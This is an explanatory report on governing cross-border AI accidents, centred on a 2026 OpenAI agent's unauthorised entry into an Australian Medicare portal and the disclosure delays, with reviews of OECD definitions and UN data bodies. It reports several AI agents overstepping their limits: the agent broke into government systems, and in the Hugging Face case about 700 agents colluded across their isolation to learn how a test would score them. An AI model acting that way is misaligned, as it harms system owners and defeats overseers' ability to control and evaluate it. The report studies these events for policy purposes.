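# Responding to AI accidents across borders: governance frameworks and the sharing of data

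## What responders to an AI accident need to know, and who holds the information

An AI accident is an unintended event in which an AI system causes harm, or enters, damages or disrupts something it should not. For example, diagnostic software may misread a scan, or an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code or using websites, may break into a network it was not asked to access. How well engineers, regulators, hospitals, police and sometimes diplomats respond depends on what they know. The company that built the system, which is often abroad, holds much of that information. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke describes AI as a technology "developed by a few but deployed to many", and notes that governments often know little about how developers build the systems their citizens use.

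### Accident, incident and hazard

The most widely shared vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, which has since built a common reporting format on it. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four sorts of harm count:

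- injury to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. Near misses fall under this heading. An earlier draft scale gave them a level of their own, but the experts dropped it, according to Perset, Aranda and colleagues (2023), in *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition*, because nobody could say objectively how close a near miss has to come. At the other end of the scale, a serious incident involves death or comparably grave harm, and a disaster is a serious incident that may overwhelm a community's capacity to cope. (The European Union's AI Act has its own legal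 category of "serious incident", which triggers a duty to report.)

"Accident" is narrower than "incident" because it excludes deliberate harm. The OECD's definition of an incident includes intentional misuse, so it covers state-sponsored hackers' use of Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up espionage, which was not an accident. Perset and colleagues note that cybersecurity specialists avoid the word "accident" because it is misleading when someone intended the harm. They also found that "accident" usually implies greater severity. The international scale for nuclear events, for instance, reserves the word for level 4 and above. An AI accident need not be severe in that sense, and the term is slightly broader than "incident" in one respect, because it includes events with no proven harm. If an agent strays into a government database and leaves no provable damage, that is an accident, but under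 the OECD's scheme it might count only as a hazard until someone shows harm.

### Five steps, four kinds of information

Responders to an AI accident warn the people at risk, contain the damage, investigate the cause, help the people harmed, and draw lessons to prevent the same failure from recurring. These five steps overlap, but they require different information.

An *alert* is a first notice that gives only what happened, where, when and whom to contact. *Technical evidence* means the logs, transcripts, model details and test results that investigators need to find the cause. *Personal data* identifies users and victims. *Hazardous detail* is anything that would help someone repeat the harm or make it worse, such as a working method for breaking into a system that its owner has not yet repaired.

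| Step | What responders must find out | Kind of information | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | What happened, and who may be next | Alert | The developer, or a victim who notices first |
| Contain | Which system did it, whether it is still running, what weakness it used | Technical evidence, some hazardous detail | The developer, the server host, the owner of the damaged system |
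| Investigate | What instructions and safeguards the system had, and what it did in what order | Technical evidence, often with personal data and hazardous detail mixed in | The developer for the system's behaviour; deployers and victims for its effects |
| Help those harmed | Who they are and what they lost | Personal data | The deployer, the victim organisation, public agencies |
| Learn | The root cause, and whether other systems share it | Technical evidence without names or attack methods | Several developers and regulators, each with a part |

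The four kinds of information rarely come in separate files. One transcript of an agent's actions can contain a patient's record, the developer's confidential instructions and a usable attack. Someone has to separate these before the transcript can be shared, which slows an urgent response.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from agents running on its own models, one of them unreleased. The company had been testing the models' hacking ability in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with the usual blocks on dangerous cyber activity switched off. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what outsiders still needed to learn: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives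 the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to detect and then stop the breach, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, and whether any of the harm was still going on. Hugging Face could describe the damage, but nearly all of these answers were in OpenAI's records.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten documented cases. By these criteria, five cases needed international coordination, two warranted an alert, and three needed neither. They concluded that, for most types of incident, only developers can see the danger before harm occurs, and developers have the least incentive to report it. Those who could judge the harm cannot see the event that caused it. They call this pattern "detection asymmetry". For example, a developer may know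 that someone has stolen a model but have no way of knowing what the thief does with it.

Gomez and colleagues therefore want some alerts to go out before anyone has confirmed harm, provided that the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. That seems right for alerts, which take little effort to send. But ten cases, interpreted with a good deal of judgement, are a weak basis for a general law, and the sample includes exceptions. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered Russian influence campaigns that developers' monitoring data would not have revealed. In another case, an AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The maintainer knew at once, but nobody identified the agent's operator or the underlying model, so responders could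 not request the logs.

Even a developer willing to share information has only part of the record. Experts who met in London in December 2025 for the session behind The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) said that developers know how a model behaves, while deployers, the businesses and agencies that use it, see effects that developers never see. Confidentiality clauses in their contracts typically stop each side from seeing the other's data. When harm occurs, neither can tell whether the fault lay in the original model, later training for a particular purpose, the surrounding software or how people used it, and each can plausibly blame the other. Investigators often cannot establish which system was involved or where else it is running.

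### What a border changes

The Future Society observes that a model developed in one country can run on servers in a second and cause an incident in a third. The users may live in a fourth. In one such case, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health portal in 2026. The regulator in the victims' country sees the harm but may have no power over the developer. The developer's home regulator may be able to demand the logs but have no injured citizens to prompt it to do so. Authorities in the country where the servers are located may not know about the incident.

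Regulators responded in this way to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In December 2025 users began using it to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak it generated about 6,700 an hour. The users acted deliberately, so this was an incident and not an accident. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) describes what followed. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of the social network X, the European Commission ordered X to preserve documents, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter. Each had power only within its own jurisdiction. xAI then blocked the images in the places where they were illegal.

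Just Security blames a lack of infrastructure rather than a lack of political will. This is only partly convincing, because governments also disagree about how much risk and how much speech control to accept, and a hotline would not resolve that. The regulators also had the basic facts, because the images were public. But when an accident happens inside a company's own computers, foreign authorities may not learn that there is anything to investigate.

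Evidence that has to cross a border can fall under both data-transfer law and incident-reporting rules. Data-transfer law covers access from abroad as well as the physical movement of files. Legislators wrote it to protect privacy, national security and trade, and some countries also require certain data to be stored or processed at home, which is called data localisation. Incident-reporting rules are meant to make safety failures visible to an authority that can act on them. If the evidence is a log containing patients' records, a reporting rule may require a company to describe the event to its own regulator while a transfer rule restricts sending the log itself to a regulator in another country.

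Reporting rules can also prevent information from crossing borders, or even from being shared within a country. Arnold and Llerena note that some American state laws limit what a state may pass on from companies' assessments of the models they use internally. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, however, lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the Union that have signed confidentiality agreements, which need to be negotiated before an accident.

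### No treaty duty to warn

No treaty in force requires a state to warn others of an AI accident as such. Older treaties on nuclear accidents and disease would apply only if the AI accident caused an event of that kind. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has a 24-hour contact network, but it serves law enforcement among the convention's parties, and an accident with no human culprit may not qualify.

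*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe (2024), Europe's human rights organisation, as the only binding treaty on AI. Article 25 commits parties to exchange "relevant and useful information", "as appropriate", about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This includes risks that arise in research, even though the convention otherwise excludes most work on unreleased systems. But the article sets no deadline and does not specify which events trigger an exchange. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.

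The convention is also not yet in force. It takes effect at least three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). On that count, the convention cannot take effect before February 2027. Just Security proposes a quicker route through notification agreements between governments. It also proposes a network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, whose members would have to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours.

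### Openness and its costs

Sharing information about an accident lets other companies close the same weakness, victims protect themselves, and investigators test the developer's account against what others saw. Arnold and Llerena recall that after the Hugging Face breach, many of the most useful questions came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, who were working only from public facts.

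Sharing a detailed account of an accident can also harm the victims a second time by exposing them. It can reveal trade secrets or give attackers a method before the owner has fixed the vulnerability. It invites lawsuits, and companies also fear for their reputations and worry that exchanging information with rivals will breach antitrust law. These concerns deserve different weight. Protecting victims and keeping methods from attackers are safety reasons to withhold information, but fear of a lawsuit is not. Injured people may need the information to win compensation, though companies will make fewer admissions under a regime that punishes every one. The experts at The Future Society's session found no easy solution, because purely mandatory reporting can produce thin reports written for compliance and purely voluntary reporting tends to miss serious harms.

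The risks and benefits of sharing information depend on what is shared, with whom, and when. An alert reveals little, but it can still hurt a company's reputation and show attackers where to look. Hazardous details can do the most harm if misused, and few people need them. This is the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public. Where a full report would interfere with the repair, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough account later. The Future Society recommends trusted intermediaries that collect reports from many companies and pass them on without names. This would help with learning, but much less with containment, because the owner of a breached system needs to know whose agent is inside it.

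The same questions apply to an intrusion into a health portal and to a dangerous discovery that a company keeps to itself. Who knew first? Whom did they tell, and how fast? What did they hold back? Did openness or secrecy serve safety better, given what the people in charge could have known at the time?

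## An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health portal, 2026

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government agency Services Australia runs it. The agency's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service website lets anyone download figures on health spending without an account. Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally got past the public part of that site. Services Australia learned of this only when OpenAI wrote to it in September, almost twelve weeks later, and the public learned two weeks after that.

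Outsiders can follow the case unusually closely because much of the correspondence is public. On 23 November, Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published by the Australian Computer Society, arranges them into a timeline.

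### What the agent reached

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards that the company puts on its public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then found a weakness in the Medicare portal and used it to retrieve public and non-public material. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks misbehaving AI agents, cites a Guardian report that the agent also accessed three other systems that month.

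Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the event a "hack", while OpenAI called it unintentional. Both descriptions can be right. The agent broke into a computer system, but nobody had told it to, so the event was an AI accident.

OpenAI and the Australian government agreed from the start that patients' personal information did not appear to have been accessed. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had "found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". By November he had dropped the qualification and described the direct effects as minor.

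Prime Minister Albanese and OpenAI seemed to disagree about whether the agent had changed anything. When Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, he said the agent had written files to an internal server. OpenAI's public account mentioned only aggregate health statistics and internal file names, so Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) treated his statement as uncorroborated. The emails released in November largely settle the matter. They show that two weeks before Albanese spoke, OpenAI had told Services Australia that its model was able to "create and read back a small test file on the server". The model had also read parts of internal program files and settings.

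So OpenAI had told the agency more than it told the public. The remaining disagreement is small (Albanese mentioned files, while OpenAI mentioned one test file), but the omission matters because an intruder that can write to a server can do more damage than one that can only read from it. Publishing the omitted detail would not have helped an attacker, who would still have had to find the weakness.

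### Where the time went

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email and begin to assess it | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff begin to test whether the weakness is real | 87 |
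| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Some accounts give other dates. Albanese placed the breach on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). He may have been using the American date, since it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in. Novaknown's count of 84 days seems to run from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The gap was 83 days if both dates are American or both are Australian.

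For the first 54 of those days OpenAI had no record of the breach. It found the evidence by looking back through what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology OpenAI published on 28 September, begins its account of the discovery with the Hugging Face break-in of July, so one accident seems to have prompted the search that uncovered the other. Whatever monitoring OpenAI had in June did not lead anyone to act.

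Another 29 days passed between the internal record and the email. This part of the delay is much harder to excuse. OpenAI could have sent an alert with only the bare facts and supplied the rest later, though it may have wanted to establish exactly what its agent had done before it approached a foreign government. Services Australia's staff confirmed in mid-September that the weakness was real, so for almost three months anyone else who found it could have used it too. OpenAI knew about it for at least four of those weeks before the portal's owner did.

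OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. It was a reasonably complete alert that named the portal's weakness, summarised what the model had done and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but staff checked this inbox only once a day. A member of the cybersecurity team found the email during this "daily sweep", as the agency calls it, on Friday afternoon, the day after it arrived and almost 36 hours after OpenAI had sent it. Staff began testing the weakness on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, with repairs already under way.

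News of the breach took about four more days to reach the top of government. The Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute all learned of it nine days after the email. The technical staff had checked the flaw and then fixed it, which is roughly the right way to handle an ordinary software flaw. They had less reason to treat it as a matter for the Prime Minister, because the routine for a software flaw does not require staff to establish who found it or how.

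OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 92 days before the Prime Minister's office knew, and the government for nine. The government's delay was also a problem, because nine days would have been far too long if the agent had still been active or had been changing patients' records.

The last five days of the delay, between the Prime Minister's office learning of the breach and the public being told, are easier to defend. A government has good reason to fix a security hole before announcing it, which is also the rationale for coordinated disclosure. However, the released messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. They could have been worried about safety or, equally, about embarrassment.

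### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI said that the breach happened during internal training and evaluation, that its models had gone where they were not authorised to go, and that it "should have handled our response better". It called the breach a new kind of cyber incident and offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such events. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, which the chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted its initial responses "fell short". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon also said OpenAI had introduced measures to prevent a repeat.

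The claim of novelty explains some of the delay. Few companies had ever had to search billions of runs for crimes that no person had ordered, and the size of the job probably accounts for much of the 54 days. Novelty does little to explain the 29 days, because telling owners about break-ins to their computer systems is an old practice and is no harder when the intruder is software.

To its credit, OpenAI searched its records and reported what it found. Without its email, Services Australia might never have known. A company that had not searched would have had nothing to disclose and would have faced no inquiry. Any law that follows has to avoid making it safer for companies not to search.

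The Medicare breach was also one of many such incidents. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The Australian government's review notes that Anthropic has also disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia.

### Data rules, or a duty to tell?

Freer rules on moving data between countries would have made very little difference. OpenAI's email reached Australia immediately, offered evidence, and contained no patient data that needed protection. Information Age's timeline does not attribute any delay to a data-transfer law.

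Stricter data localisation rules would not have helped either, because they do not stop anyone from reaching data through a website that is accessible worldwide.

Data transfer rules could have mattered if the accident had been worse, for example if the agent had copied patients' records. Its transcript would then have contained Australians' health data, possibly on American servers. When investigators requested the technical evidence, OpenAI's lawyers would have had to ask who could see that data and where. This need not have delayed the alert, which could have left the records out.

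A duty to report would have shortened the 29 days between 12 August and OpenAI's email. If Australia had required developers to report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, counting from 12 August. That is 26 days earlier than it did. A fifteen-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email. Either rule would have given Services Australia a chance to close the security hole sooner.

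But a deadline that runs from discovery would not shorten the time before discovery, which was the longest part of the delay. To shorten that, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents, including the ones they run only for research. Australia could copy the deadlines that the European Union and California already set for reporting some AI incidents, but a version that covered only deaths, injuries and comparably grave harm would not apply to the Medicare breach, which caused no known harm of that kind.

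A known address would have saved days, less than the weeks a duty could have saved. OpenAI's choice of inbox was defensible, since the agency had created it for reports of this kind. But OpenAI had no address where an official on duty would read the message, recognise that a foreign company's agent had broken into a government system, and know whom to call. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that Albanese later put his "extreme concern" to Altman. The two could reach each other, but only after the news had made its way up from a shared inbox.

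### The rapid review and the planned law

The government commissioned a rapid review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ran it with five other bodies, including Services Australia, which therefore helped judge its own handling of the email. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It withheld the rest of the review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The full review has since appeared on the department's website.

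PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "were inadequate", although it described the company's engagement since then as constructive. It also found that officials had designed and tested their procedures for malicious attacks, and that these did not help anyone recognise an accident of this kind. Because staff were unsure whether the breach was new, nobody considered early on what it meant for policy. The review calls for technical agencies to share information faster with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who can bring in the rest of government.

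Like Gomez and colleagues, the review starts from the fact that developers see the most of what their models do. It therefore wants cooperation, with requirements for "prompt and detailed information sharing" behind it. Several recommendations follow from this:

- Recommendation 1 asks the government to strengthen its exchange of information with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. It suggests secondments and technical placements inside those companies.
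- Recommendation 2 asks it to keep encouraging them to do research and safety work in Australia, so that the government has more leverage over them.
- Recommendation 3 asks it to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The reports would cover misaligned behaviour (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) as well as breaches by agents.
- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways to support timely reporting, including reports of near misses. One option is legal protection for those who disclose, modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident.
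- Recommendation 8 asks officials to consider changes to the criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

Recommendation 3 would have covered the Medicare breach, because it does not depend on how much harm the agent did. Including near misses might also have covered the agent's failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare.

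None of this binds developers yet. The government has only agreed to "consider" a duty, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations contain no reporting rule or start date. The ministers' announcement went further than the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a plan for an AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach their security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government rapidly of cybersecurity incidents. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government intends to put the legislation to parliament in 2027. Until it publishes a bill, it will be unclear how many hours "rapidly" means, or whether the time limit would run from when an agent goes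 wrong or from when the company finds out.

Even a strict law might be hard to apply to the events of June, because OpenAI was running the agent internally and no Australian customer was using it. Australia can threaten penalties against a company that wants to do business there, but it has much less leverage over a developer with no staff, customers or property in the country. Recommendation 2, which looks like industrial policy, makes more sense given this limit, because a company with a laboratory in Sydney has something to lose there.

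### How much power should the state gain?

The plan would give the state considerable new power after an accident whose direct effects the Prime Minister called minor. Officials could demand access to a company's unreleased models and punish it for how it runs its own research, and prosecutors might gain a new offence. Novaknown remarked in September that the established record was "narrower than the rhetoric", and the emails released since then support this on patients' data, though not on the test file. Another objection is that the government did not promptly read the email OpenAI sent it. A new regulator would have opened that email sooner only if someone had told OpenAI to write to it.

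The objection is strongest against the criminal offence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher whom the Guardian quoted, thinks the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". He may be right about fines, but the email of 10 September was a voluntary confession, and a company that feared prosecution might have asked its lawyers whether to send it. Recommendations 4 and 8 conflict here. The government could reconcile them by protecting what a company reports promptly and reserving the harshest penalties for concealment, but it has not yet said it will.

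The objection is much weaker against a duty to notify. Under such a duty, a company would have to give the party it has harmed a few facts that it already has. Officials would gain no control over research and no access to trade secrets. OpenAI has accepted that it should have done better. The power to inspect models is a larger step, and the case for it has to rest on accidents worse than this one. The review says that its concern is incidents "of greater scale, complexity and consequence". The Australian Computer Society raised a more practical doubt when it asked where the government would find people able to carry out the inspections.

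### What METR could see of the Hugging Face break-in

A developer can also choose to let outsiders investigate, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days' work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts showing what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly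 to learn how OpenAI's automated test would score them. As far as the published record shows, no government saw evidence this detailed about the Medicare agent.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of its safeguards. The investigation therefore could not cover most of what Arnold and Llerena had said outsiders needed to know, such as how long detection took. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, because they had too much material to read themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models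 that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading and sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably. The investigators were free to publish the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the removals noted in their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that on the day their 91-page report appeared, OpenAI published its own 37-page account, which covers the time before and after the attack. METR had not seen that account beforehand.

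Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* praised the investigators but criticized the terms they worked under. One argued that a report OpenAI could edit was not independent, and wanted the kind of access that American air-accident investigators have. That is too harsh on the findings, several of which embarrass OpenAI, and the company did provide much more data when the investigators said the first sets were incomplete. But the complaint about the arrangement is sound, and the investigators partly concede it. They write that they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They would have had less reason to worry about this if they had had a legal right to the evidence.

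## The United Nations: a proposal on data flows and the new AI bodies

Australia and OpenAI dealt with the Medicare breach between themselves. That would have been much harder if the agent had entered health portals in thirty countries. The United Nations (UN) is the one organisation that nearly all of those countries would belong to. So far it has a research proposal on moving data between countries, a non-binding agreement on digital policy, and three new bodies that discuss data and AI. Governments didn't create any of the three bodies to handle accidents, but each could do part of that work.

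### The United Nations University brief

Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich (2023) made the proposal in *Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows*, a brief for the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research and teaching arm. Tshilidzi Marwala heads the university and ranks as a UN under-secretary-general, but the brief is not binding, and a disclaimer separates the authors' views from the university's official policy.

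They argue that an AI system trained on data from only a few countries is more likely to be biased when people use it elsewhere, so they want data to cross borders freely and securely. They accept that governments have good reasons to restrict data flows, including privacy, security and the fear of foreign surveillance. But because each government sets different restrictions, companies have to duplicate their systems, the internet breaks up into national territories, and countries with little data of their own fall further behind.

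The paper lists ten ways in which national rules diverge. Three concern whether data may leave a country: localisation requirements, the legal mechanisms for a transfer, and exemptions. Four concern how strict a law is: its reach beyond the country's borders, the level of protection it demands, the penalties, and people's rights to see, correct or delete their data. The other three are reasons for the differences: distrust of foreign governments' access to data, cultural attitudes to privacy, and trade policy.

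Government access to data would probably cause the most trouble in an accident. Marwala and colleagues discuss it as a surveillance risk, but a safety regulator that asks a foreign company for its logs is also seeking government access to data held abroad. A rule meant to prevent foreign spying could therefore block the regulator too. The obvious remedy is an exemption. Marwala and colleagues give journalism, art and research as examples, and a government could add accident investigations.

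Their survey of national laws was already slightly out of date. They describe an Indian data protection bill as under consideration, although the government had withdrawn it in 2022 and parliament had passed a different law in August 2023.

### What the ten recommendations would do

The recommendations fall into four groups (the numbers are the authors' own):

- To make national rules fit together, governments would agree common data protection standards (1), recognise one another's frameworks where the goals are the same (6), and set standards that let data move in compliance with local law (7).
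- To protect the data, they would make its custodians open about their practices and answerable for breaches (2), balance localisation against free movement (3), strengthen encryption rules (8), and fund research on privacy (9).
- To bring more people in, they would help developing countries build infrastructure and skills (4) and hold discussions that include companies, academics and civil society (5).
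- To get particular data moving, they would ease the flow of whatever the UN's Sustainable Development Goals require, including people's own health records (10).

Mutual recognition would have helped if the agent in the Medicare breach had copied patients' records. If Australia and the United States had already accepted each other's safeguards, OpenAI's lawyers would have had less to settle before sending the transcript. Interoperable standards could specify in advance which details to remove and how to label the rest. Spending on skills would help countries where nobody can read such a transcript. Services Australia's staff confirmed the portal's weakness the day after they began testing it, and many governments could not have done that.

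All of this helps only after someone has decided to share. Recommendation 2 looks closest to a duty to disclose, because it calls for "data custodians" to be transparent and accountable when data is breached. The custodian of the Medicare data was Services Australia. Read literally, the recommendation would therefore hold the victim accountable for the breach and place no duty on the developer whose agent caused it, at least until the developer held a copy of the data itself.

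Marwala and colleagues mention coordinated incident response once, in a passage on cybersecurity. They warn that an attack on one country's power grid can disrupt supply chains elsewhere, and they call for governments to share intelligence about threats and coordinate their responses. Like Australia's procedures, the passage is written for incidents with an attacker. None of the ten recommendations develops the idea, and they propose no mechanism for AI accidents that would specify which events to report, by when and to whom. The omission was reasonable in 2023, when few AI systems could act by themselves and the brief's subject was access to data, but it means the brief offers little help with the first hours of an accident.

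### A recommendation to promote localisation

Recommendation 3 is headed "Promoting data localization", although the brief blames localisation for raising costs, stifling innovation and splitting up the internet. The text under the heading says that localisation can ease worries about security and privacy, but warns that an "overly restrictive approach can hinder economic growth" and asks policymakers to strike a balance. The heading is probably just badly worded, but it also appears in the list of recommended actions on the first page, so a minister who read no further would take away advice that the brief mostly argues against.

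They do not explain where the balance lies, but their introduction offers a usable test, which is to treat risks in proportion and consider how sensitive the data is and why someone wants it. By that test, no localisation rule should delay an alert, because an alert is urgent and contains no personal data. A transcript full of patients' records, however, could reasonably stay in the country while foreign engineers examined it there under supervision. Localisation can also help investigators, because a local court can usually order a company to hand over a log kept locally. It does harm when the only people who understand the model are abroad and the rule stops them from seeing the log.

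The brief's best example of a compromise comes from Macau, which is part of China but has its own data protection law. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Macau's government launched a health-code system that could transfer health data between Macau and the mainland. The system ran on a blockchain, a shared record that is difficult for any one party to alter unnoticed. It allowed officials to transfer one kind of data for one purpose without first aligning the two sets of laws.

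A channel for accident evidence could follow that pattern, but it would be harder to build. Macau and the mainland are under the same national government and faced the same emergency. An agent's transcript is also larger and less predictable than a health code.

### Data free flow with trust

Marwala and colleagues take their guiding phrase, "the free flow of data with trust", from the Japanese government, which introduced the idea in 2019. Under this idea, data should move freely between countries as long as people can be confident that privacy, security and intellectual property remain protected in the receiving country. It was meant as a compromise between unrestricted flow and national barriers.

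Governments have endorsed the phrase more readily than they have applied it. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted it at Osaka in June 2019, but India, Indonesia and South Africa did not join the accompanying declaration on digital trade talks. In 2023 the G7, a group of large wealthy democracies, agreed on a permanent arrangement for developing the idea, which the OECD now hosts. The firmest results are between partners that already trusted each other. Japan and the European Union, for example, have added rules to their trade agreement that forbid most data localisation requirements.

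There is still no agreed test of what counts as trust. For an investigator, the closest thing is a declaration that OECD members and the European Union adopted in December 2022, which sets out principles for government access to personal data held by companies. It covers access by police and national security agencies, so it may not apply to a regulator investigating an AI accident.

### The Global Digital Compact and its data working group

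UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus in September 2024. It is a political commitment, not a treaty. On AI, it led to a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue. On data, governments promised to support interoperability between national, regional and international policies (paragraph 48, which appears in ITU's *Interoperable data governance*). They also asked the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) to set up a working group.

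The CSTD Working Group on Data Governance has a mandate to discuss data governance "at all levels as relevant for development". Half of its 54 members are states, and the rest come from outside government. Its *Terms of Reference* (2025) require it to send a progress report to the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026. The group had a "zero draft", a first text for negotiation, on its agenda that June, according to the *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. UNCTAD scheduled a further meeting for 4–5 November to prepare the report, according to its notice of the *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*.

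The working group advises on rules, so it cannot receive, verify or pass on incident reports. It could still help by recommending that countries let accident evidence cross borders on agreed terms, for example with names and attack methods removed. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that promotes better use of data, quotes the zero draft as stating that AI systems depend on "data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability". This mainly concerns the data that goes into AI systems, while accident investigators need the records those systems produce.

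### The Scientific Panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are mandated to assess the evidence on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks without telling governments what to do. The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

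In that preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes much the same problem as Gomez and colleagues. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see "the testing data that developers choose to share". The Panel concludes that without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The Medicare breach shows that goodwill may not be enough, since OpenAI itself had no record of it when the report came out.

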